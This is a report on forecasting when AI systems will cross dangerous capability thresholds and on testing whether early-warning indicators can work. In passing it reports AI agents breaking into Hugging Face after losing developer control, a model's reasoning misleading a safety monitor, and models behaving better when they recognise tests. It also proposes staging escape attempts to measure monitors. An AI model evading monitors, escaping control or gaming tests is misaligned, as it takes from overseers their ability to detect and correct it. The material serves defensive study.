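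Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI, and found hardly any difference in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of a fast rise in the time horizon may reflect this easy stretch, and the same rate of improvement would then look slower on longer tasks.

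### Two breaks that appeared in different measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

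Confirming the break took two years, longer than the entire 18-month warning in the invented example. METR suspected a break in March 2025 but had only six data points to support the faster rate. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested how well several possible curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

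A second break appeared in 2026, this time in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A model that always gives the correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

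In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

| Measure | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | Rose 90% faster from April 2024 | No matching break |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | Fell seven times faster from February |

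Someone who followed only one of these measures would have missed a break in the other. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. The 2026 break in loss did not show up in the broader measures. METR's hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better predictor of text may gain less from thinking for longer.

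It is also unclear how long the faster fall will last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the steep line is a one-off recovery, and anyone who extrapolates it will expect the next threshold too early. If AI systems are speeding up the research themselves, extrapolating a straight line will place the next threshold too late. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a third possibility from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

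With 13 models, it is easier to establish that the slope changed than to explain why. In February 2026, the month when the fitted line bends, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but a developer could not have used it to predict when models would cross a capability threshold.

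### Open problems in mathematics

The rate at which prominent open problems in mathematics were resolved barely changed for decades, then rose suddenly in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. Fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year, and the previous record for a whole year was four. A forecaster extrapolating from those years would have expected perhaps one or two resolutions in 2026.

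The number of famous problems solved is an all-or-nothing score like the one in the ten-step example. A proof with one wrong step does not count, so models could improve at mathematics for years without changing the total. Once they are good enough to solve one hard problem, they may be able to solve many others of similar difficulty, and companies can try them all at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. The model had completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive consumer service.

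Results on easier mathematics gave some warning. In July 2025, almost a year before the wave of famous results, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But success on problems with known solutions did not show how much more a model had to improve to solve problems that had defeated professionals.

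OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster some months before the wave, but the company published the data only in November, when much of the wave had passed. To foresee the wave from this data, even people inside the company would have needed to know which abilities to expect at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about advanced AI, commented that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Knowing this is as important for predicting when a threshold will be crossed as forecasting the loss itself.

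### What experts expected

Expert forecasts could in principle link a trend to a dangerous ability, but their record on AI test scores is poor. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares results with predictions that paid forecasters had made in 2021. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later, but it scored 50%. Progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate interference, however, was slightly slower than they predicted.

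The most relevant study on dangerous abilities is *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That estimate would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

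Most of the experts thought that AI would reach this level between 2030 and 2040. The survey ended in early 2025. That April, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 appeared to have reached that level already. o3 scored 44% on the test, while individual virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

The forecasts proved wrong by at least five years within a few months of the survey, so a break in the trend is unlikely to explain the error. The experts had more probably misjudged what existing models could do. This is the same mistake as starting the invented example at 1 when the true score is 2 or 4, and better extrapolation cannot correct it. Developers can easily reduce such errors by showing forecasters current test results before asking them for a date.

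The biological forecasts also show why correctly predicting when AI will reach a test score does not predict when the danger itself will arrive. Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but overestimated how many people using AI would complete the work in the novice laboratory trial.

### A threshold that may already be behind

Even the date of a past crossing can be uncertain. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet"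 the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If the true figure is in the lower part of the interval, Anthropic had not crossed it. Outsiders cannot narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative.

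The second condition is harder to check, since it depends on why progress accelerated:

- METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would also have led Anthropic to buy more computing power for experiments. Counting that separately reduces AI's share to below half.
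- nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same gain from reasoning models, arriving later.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A gain from reasoning models raises the rate of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could raise it repeatedly. Cotra estimates how much research work would have to increase for overall progress to double. Computing power also contributes to progress, so research methods must improve two to three times as fast. If methods depend about equally on researchers' work and on experiments, the amount of research work must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough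 estimate is ten times. Anthropic employees informally reported about twelve.

That agreement is suggestive, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence, and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. If Cotra is right, forecasters should expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, and estimates that assume a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late.

### Alert levels and safety margins

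Companies try to allow for such errors by acting before a model reaches the threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an alert threshold below each critical level of ability. The alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Google reported that later versions might reach the critical level within a few months.

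The right size for such a margin depends on the trend. If a company tests its models every *m* months and then needs *s* months to install safeguards, the alert level should be lower than the threshold by a factor of

2^((*m* + *s*)/*D*).

If a company tests every three months, needs three months to prepare safeguards, and sees capability double every six months, it should set the alert level at half the threshold. If the doubling time falls to three months, the alert level should be a quarter of the threshold. If the company keeps it at half, a model could pass the alert level just after one test and reach the threshold by the next, leaving no time to prepare safeguards.

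Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured the margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It required tests after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold margin. In the worst case, a model's effective compute could increase almost fourfold before the next test, which would leave a margin of only about 1.5-fold.

An early warning of this kind has worked at least once. In February 2025 OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and predicted that they would cross this threshold soon. In July OpenAI began to treat its new ChatGPT agent as having crossed it and added the corresponding safeguards. Five months was enough time to prepare. But OpenAI made both the prediction and the later judgement, and it made that judgement as a precaution,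 without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way.

The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also requires companies that sign it to make forecasts. Under its safety chapter, signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The chapter also requires safety margins that allow for later improvements in a model, tests that underestimate it, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

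This duty could gradually produce a set of dated forecasts to score against events, which conflict researchers have and AI developers lack. But outsiders could score the forecasts only if companies published them, and the code doesn't require companies to publish more than a summary of their frameworks.

Pachocki has proposed common limits based on loss and other measures. Each developer would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warned, as Lorica notes, that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. Companies' agreement to use loss would therefore make it a worse indicator of ability.

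A margin does not help if a single new model improves by more than that margin. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. It had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, for non-novel ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

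It is reasonable to doubt that an alert level will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. If the alert level is half the threshold and each new model scores 50% higher than the last, at least one model will score between the two levels. But if a new model triples the score, it can go from just below the alert level to well past the threshold. The leap in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 shows that steps can become much larger than in earlier years. Developers can still break a large step into smaller ones by testing unfinished versions during training. However, models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes any reassuring result less certain.

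### From the first crossing to the next

When the best model crosses a capability threshold, it is a first occurrence. Other developers will usually cross the same threshold later, and forecasters can then learn from the earlier case. These later crossings matter most when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download and run it, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it after release.

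Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The delay was longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October, estimated it at six to seven months.

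These figures are a more useful warning than most forecasts of a first crossing because they start from an event that has already happened. If a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaw, defenders can assume that attackers will be able to run a comparable model on their own computers within about half a year. Defenders then know which ability to prepare for and can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws before attackers have a comparable one.

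The next delay could be shorter or longer, though, because each estimate describes how long open-weight developers took to match an earlier closed model. An average over many benchmarks may also be wrong for a particular dangerous ability, as the difference between three months and six or seven shows. Raschka counts from the public release of closed models, so a company can give defenders more time by telling them about a crossing when it first sees one in an internal model.

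## How to tell when an indicator cannot give warning

Defenders can check an estimated delay of six months against earlier delays. But most AI indicators are meant to warn of events that have never happened before, so people may not notice that an indicator is useless until it fails. A few calculations can identify many of these useless indicators in advance.

### Tests to run before relying on an indicator

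| Question | What to compute | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict onsets? | AUC and precision on cases that were quiet beforehand | AUC near 0.5, precision near the base rate |
| Does it improve on simple forecasts? | The same score for a no-change forecast and for the base rate | No clear gain |
| Does it predict when as well as where? | The score after replacing each forecast with that place's or system's average | The score hardly falls |
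| How many alarms are false? | False alarms per true warning | More alarms than anyone can respond to |
| Is the warning early enough? | Lead time minus the time needed to confirm the alarm and act | Zero or less for most events |
| Does past experience apply? | Whether the new case lies within the range of past data | A value or combination never seen before |
| Can anyone alter the reading? | Readings from announced tests, disguised tests and independent testers | The readings differ |

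The no-change forecast predicts that nothing will happen in every quiet case, so it can't rank those cases by risk. A better comparison uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting a zero chance gives a Brier score equal to the base rate, and an indicator should at least score lower than that.

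In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues tested a famous model of civil war in this way. James Fearon and David Laitin built the model to explain wars, and many of its predictors are statistically significant. Ward and colleagues used it with data through 1999 to forecast onsets from 2000 to 2009.

| Alarm level | Onsets caught, out of 33 | False alarms | False alarms per onset caught |
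|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 | 9 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 | 17 |
| 5% | 21 | 508 | 24 |

The model's Brier score was 0.029 (lower is better). The counts imply about 1,300 country-years, so a forecast of zero risk everywhere would have scored better, at about 0.025. The test is harsh because Ward and colleagues let each country's risk accumulate for every year without a war, so the model predicted 81 onsets in total when 33 occurred. It still shows that a predictor can be statistically significant but of little use for warning.

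The result of such a comparison can depend on which score analysts use. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the new HydraNet model and an earlier VIEWS model both clearly beat the no-change forecast on most scores, but that forecast remained competitive on the Brier score. Analysts should therefore choose the score before they see the results. They can also estimate in advance how many false alarms they would have to accept for each level of missed events. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) does this for the signs of slowing recovery that may precede a tipping point, and finds that reliable detection can be difficult even under the most favourable assumptions.

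Replacing each forecast for a place with that place's average forecast removes all information about timing. If the score stays the same, the indicator only identifies risky places. This was mostly true of the models that Blattman and colleagues built for Colombia and Indonesia. The AI equivalent is an indicator that always assigns the highest risk to the most capable model. It may correctly identify the most dangerous model without showing when anything will happen.

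An alarm that comes too late to act on should count as a miss. Suppose an indicator gives more than 30 days' warning of four events out of ten, less than 30 days' warning of three, and no warning of the other three. Its hit rate is 70% if every alarm counts, but 40% if a government needs 30 days to confirm an alarm and respond.

The range test has to check combinations of measurements too, not just each measurement separately. A dataset may include capable AI models without internet access and weak models with it, but no capable models with internet access. A capable model that goes online is then a new case, even though neither of its features is new. Statistical models usually produce a forecast for such a case without any sign that something is wrong. A random forest, for example, averages the outcomes of past cases, so it treats a value far above the range of its data like the highest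 value in that range.

Theory can sometimes replace past data, but only if it identifies the right thing to measure. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that the most common signs of slowing recovery can be absent before a collapse, even in fairly simple models of ecosystems. A system with several parts may become unstable in only one direction, such as a particular balance between young and adult animals, and someone who measures a different quantity may see no change. Boerlijst and colleagues add that scientists often learn enough to choose the right measurement only after the system has collapsed.

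The last test matters most when the reading is reassuring. An army can disguise its preparations, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a company can choose which results to publish. If disguised tests or outside testers get worse results than the company's own tests, the reassuring reading has little value. If nobody can make that comparison, we don't know whether the indicator passes.

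### Data leakage

An indicator may pass these tests only because of data leakage, an error that gives a model information in testing that it would not have in real use. For instance, one medical study predicted which patients had high blood pressure using data that included whether they took drugs for it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

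They also checked research on civil war, where several studies had reported that complex machine-learning methods were far better than logistic regression. An earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), gives the details. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were exactly the four that claimed an advantage for complex methods. Three of the four reported AUCs:

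| Study | Best complex model, as published | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Muchlinski and colleagues tested their model on data with more than 95% of the values missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 predictors. They filled the gaps with a program whose inputs included whether each country had gone to war, so the filled-in values revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict. The random forest benefited most because these values fell within narrow ranges, which it could isolate through a series of yes-or-no questions. A model that gives each predictor a single weight can't do this. The other two studies in the table reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had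 filled in.

In the fourth study, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) included predictors that recorded wars already in progress. Their best models were 99.0% accurate, which they compared with 86.1% for a forecast of peace everywhere. After correction, the best model was 97.5% accurate, the same as a forecast that repeated the previous year's outcome.

Complex methods may still help in some cases, despite the re-analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that a test with 95% of its data missing is poor even without leakage. The four studies also used yearly country data, such as agricultural exports, and complex methods may work better with other data. Mueller and Rauh, who kept later information out of their tests, found that a random forest using news text could forecast hard onsets.

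Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of the four errors from the papers alone. They needed the code and data, which AI companies often keep private. Leakage can also occur when a developer uses a known incident to improve a monitor and then tests the monitor on the same incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

### Precursors chosen in hindsight

After a disaster, investigators often find something unusual that happened beforehand and call it a precursor. To learn whether it could have served as a warning, they also have to count the times it appeared and nothing followed. In an invented record of 1,000 months, the full count might be:

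| | Event followed | No event followed |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor appeared | 9 | 291 |
| No precursor | 1 | 699 |

The precursor came before nine of the ten events, but it appeared 300 times, so only 3% of its appearances were followed by an event, compared with a base rate of 1%. If it had appeared in 891 of the 990 months without an event, or 90%, it would have been as common in those months as before events and would have carried no information. An investigator who studied only the ten events could not distinguish these two cases, because the precursor came before nine of them in both.

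The underlying error is the prosecutor's fallacy. In a 1968 case, a mathematics instructor told a California court that fewer than 1 in 12 million people would match a witness's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The figure was the chance that a random innocent person would match, not the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a large population, several innocent people may fit the description. Similarly, a pattern that is very unlikely in any one month may occur several times by chance in a long record.

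Boettiger and Hastings showed that studies of past collapses are prone to this error. They simulated an animal population that could die out only by chance, and found that even when the usual warning signs appeared, it was more likely to recover than to collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any large chance swing can produce similar signs, whether or not a collapse follows. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signs but never have a sudden transition.

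To avoid this error, investigators can write down exactly what counts as a precursor and then search the whole record for it, including data from systems in which nothing went wrong. For AI incidents, developers would need to keep records of ordinary runs and dismissed alerts as well as failures.

### What a few events can show

Even a test without these errors shows little if it contains few events. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil war model with a published AUC of 0.85 and found that its test data contained only 11 onsets. The 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives in the same study. Nine of the 12 papers they reviewed compared models without reporting any measure of uncertainty.

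The simplest case is a record with no events. If the chance of an event in each independent trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes, for small medical trials, that greater certainty requires a higher bound. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

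The bound also assumes that testers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before trusting a report of none. If a monitor detects only one failure in five, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 15/*n*, or 1.5% after 1,000 runs. The runs must also be independent and resemble real use, because even a thousand runs of a harmless exercise reveal almost nothing about a dangerous one.

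The same reasoning applies to hit rates. An indicator that catches 37% of events has a 5% chance of catching three in a row, so a perfect record on three events is compatible with a true hit rate of only 37%.

| Events, all of them caught | Lowest compatible hit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Showing that an indicator catches at least 90% of events takes 29 hits without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to 46 events. For an event that happens once a decade, collecting 29 cases would take almost three centuries, and the causes would probably have changed long before then.

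False alarm rates are easier to establish because quiet periods are plentiful, but the required rates can be very low. In the earlier example of countries after a long peace, the false alarm rate had to be about 0.16% for half of the alarms to be right. Showing that the rate is no higher takes about 1,900 quiet months without a false alarm. One country would need more than 150 years to provide them, but 190 countries would need ten months if their false alarms are independent. AI developers have less independent data to pool because there are few leading companies and many products rely on the same models.

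An indicator can score at most one hit on an event expected only once, and none if the event never happens. Even after a hit, the indicator's true hit rate could still be as low as 5%, and the event has already happened. For the most serious AI events, a track record therefore can't show that an indicator works before it is needed, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

### Substitutes for a track record

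Forecasters can register their predictions before the outcome is known. In the second VIEWS competition, Hegre and colleagues published the entries before the forecast period began, so no one could adjust a model to fit the results. The tree-based models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* had beaten simple benchmarks in nearly every test on past years. In the forecast period, they ranked first among the entries for the map grid, but, contrary to what those tests suggested, the Conflictology benchmark still led PRIO's interim standings.

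For a first occurrence, forecasters can register predictions only about earlier steps, such as when a model will reach a certain test score. Anyone who uses their record must then assume that people who predict those steps well will also predict the event well. The predictions also need dates and probabilities to be scored.

Developers can also plant test cases by staging the event without advance notice to the people and software monitoring for it. A company could repeatedly instruct an agent to try to leave its test environment, varying the method each time. It could then count how often its monitors raise an alarm. Collecting twenty-nine cases this way might take days instead of centuries. The exercise should include the staff who respond to alarms, because OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert before the Hugging Face breach but let the evaluation continue.

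Planted cases are useful only if real ones resemble them. Testers can stage only what they have thought of, so the hit rate for an unexpected kind of failure will probably be lower. An agent told to escape may also behave differently from one that escapes for its own reasons or by accident.

A third substitute is success on milder events, which are usually more common. Relying on it assumes that mild and serious events have the same causes and give the same signs. Suppose an indicator catches 90% of minor breaches, but half of all serious breaches have a different cause that it cannot detect. If it catches 90% of the other half, it catches only 45% of serious breaches overall, and testing it on more minor breaches would not reveal this.

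All three are better at ruling out an indicator than at confirming one. For example, a monitor that misses simple planted cases is unlikely to catch a subtle real one, but catching every planted case doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch the event it was built for.

### The tests applied to AI

The table applies the tests to one indicator for each type of AI event. The misuse event is a first mass-casualty attack. The loss-of-control event is a first case of great damage that people struggle to contain. The capability event is AI crossing a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research.

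| Test | Misuse: laboratory trials with novices | Loss of control: alerts that agents are evading controls | Capability: trend in METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts onsets | Unknown, no attack to test on | Unknown, no serious case to test on | Unknown, at most one crossing, and its date is disputed |
| Improves on simple forecasts | Unknown | Unknown | Pass for task length, unknown for the threshold |
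| Predicts when as well as where | Fail, does not measure intent | Unknown, preceded one lesser breach | Unknown, dates task lengths but not the threshold |
| Few false alarms | Unknown | Unknown, OpenAI has published no count | Unknown, no agreed alarm level |
| Early enough | Unknown | Pass for one lesser breach, unknown for a serious case | Unknown |
| Within past range | Fail, tested only models from mid-2025 | Unknown, models and tasks keep changing | Fail, unreliable above 16 hours |
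| Reading hard to alter | Unknown | Fail, a model's own reasoning misled a similar monitor at Anthropic | Unknown |

Developers could resolve some of the unknowns now by publishing how many alerts they investigated and how many were false, and by letting outsiders plant test cases. The first row will stay unknown for misuse and loss of control until a serious case occurs.

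## Acting without reliable warning

A forecast can be wrong most of the time and still be worth acting on. It depends on what the action costs and how much harm it might prevent. The cost model that Mueller and Rauh built for conflict prevention leads to a simple rule. A government should act when

risk × effectiveness × damage > cost.

Risk is the chance of the event if nobody acts, and effectiveness is the chance that the action prevents it. Mueller and Rauh assume that a month of prevention in one country costs $1 billion and that an outbreak causes $100 billion of damage. If prevention works one time in four, it pays once the risk exceeds 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. If it works one time in twenty, the risk has to exceed 20%.

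Mueller and Rauh then looked for the cutoffs that would have minimised total costs from 2005 to 2020, using their model's actual forecasts. These were 4.7% and about 20%, close to what the rule gives. With the more effective kind of prevention, governments would have acted about 25 times a month, and 16% of those actions would have come just before an outbreak. The average action would so have cost $1 billion and prevented $4 billion of damage, saving about $13 trillion in total. With the less effective kind, the total saving would have been $1 trillion. Acting in every peaceful country every month would have lost money, because an outbreak follows only about 3% of peaceful months.

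The assumed costs and success rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the results of prevention outside countries with a history of conflict. Other assumptions lead to very different returns. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimates prevention returns 26 to 75 dollars per dollar spent in countries that have not yet had a conflict.

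### Cheap measures and costly ones

The detector in the earlier Bayes' rule example catches 80% of onsets and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases. The table shows the maximum value of a month of prevention in a country that has long been at peace, assuming an outbreak causes $100 billion in damage.

| Detector | Risk of an outbreak | If prevention works one time in four | If it works one time in twenty |
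|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.04% | $11 million | $2 million |
| None in use | 0.2% | $50 million | $10 million |
| Alarm | 1.6% | $400 million | $80 million |

In the third column, a measure that costs less than 11 million dollars is worth taking even when the detector gives no alarm. A measure that costs more than 400 million is not worth taking even after an alarm, which rules out the billion-dollar intervention. The detector affects the decision only for measures between those amounts. As a detector gets worse, that range shrinks towards 50 million dollars from both sides. Poor prediction therefore weakens the case for costly measures first. A mediation visit or a small monitoring team may be justified without any forecast.

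The rule is harder to use for a first occurrence, because the risk and a measure's effectiveness are guesses and the damage may be enormous. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a $1 billion measure has a 1% chance of preventing it. The measure passes the test if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. With numbers like these, people can justify almost any measure by assuming it has a small chance of working, including measures that conflict with each other. They also need to estimate the harm a measure might do and what else the money could buy.

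### Reporting the first case

Some measures depend only on noticing the first case quickly, not on foreseeing it. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. If infections double every week, a country that reports its first case does so about ten weeks earlier than one that waits for a thousand cases.

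AI law mostly responds to harm that has already occurred, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU AI Act require actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in the two laws that clearly works without confirmed harm, the SB 53 provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

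Waiting for harm is a problem because the people who see the danger often don't see the damage. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model but not learn what the thief does with it. The victims may never know that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose immediate reporting of three kinds of event, whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The third kind would presumably have applied to OpenAI's agents more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

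The researchers applied all eight of their criteria to ten real incidents. By these criteria, five incidents warranted international coordination and two warranted an alert. The criteria screened out the other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The exercise shows which known incidents the criteria would catch, but not how many harmless events would also meet them.

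False alarms would probably be most common for biological weapons. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and because the disease no longer circulates, one confirmed case is always an emergency. No comparable test can show that a user asking about toxins intends harm, and requiring every such conversation to be reported could make a dangerous one harder to find among the harmless ones.

A one-case trigger is also unsuitable for harm that is always present, because it would never switch off. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. AI companies do not yet define the harms in the same way, and would have to do so first.

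### Safeguards that need no date

A company that keeps offline backups can recover from a ransomware attack whether a person or an AI agent carried it out, and whether it comes next week or in ten years. To decide whether the backups are worth paying for, the company needs only a rough idea of how often such attacks happen. A safeguard is also worth more if it works against several threats. Suppose AI-assisted epidemics have a 1% chance of occurring each year, natural ones have a 2% chance, and both do equal damage. Faster vaccine production would then be worth three times as much as an equally effective measure that worked only against AI-assisted epidemics.

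Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on well-behaved models and restricted access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that efforts to manage AI risk concentrated on which capabilities developers build and release, and proposed that society also learn to avoid, defend against and remedy the harm those capabilities cause.

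The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the drawbacks of restricting what companies can release and favours building resilience, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. The argument for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks and epidemics, because societies have recovered from both before, and weakest for a permanent loss of control, which by definition rules out recovery.

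Indicators are still needed even with resilience. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that automates its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

### Slower steps between models

If nobody can tell which model will be the first dangerous one, developers can leave more time to study each model before building the next. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

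In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside each company. The government could also block dangerous training or releases. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

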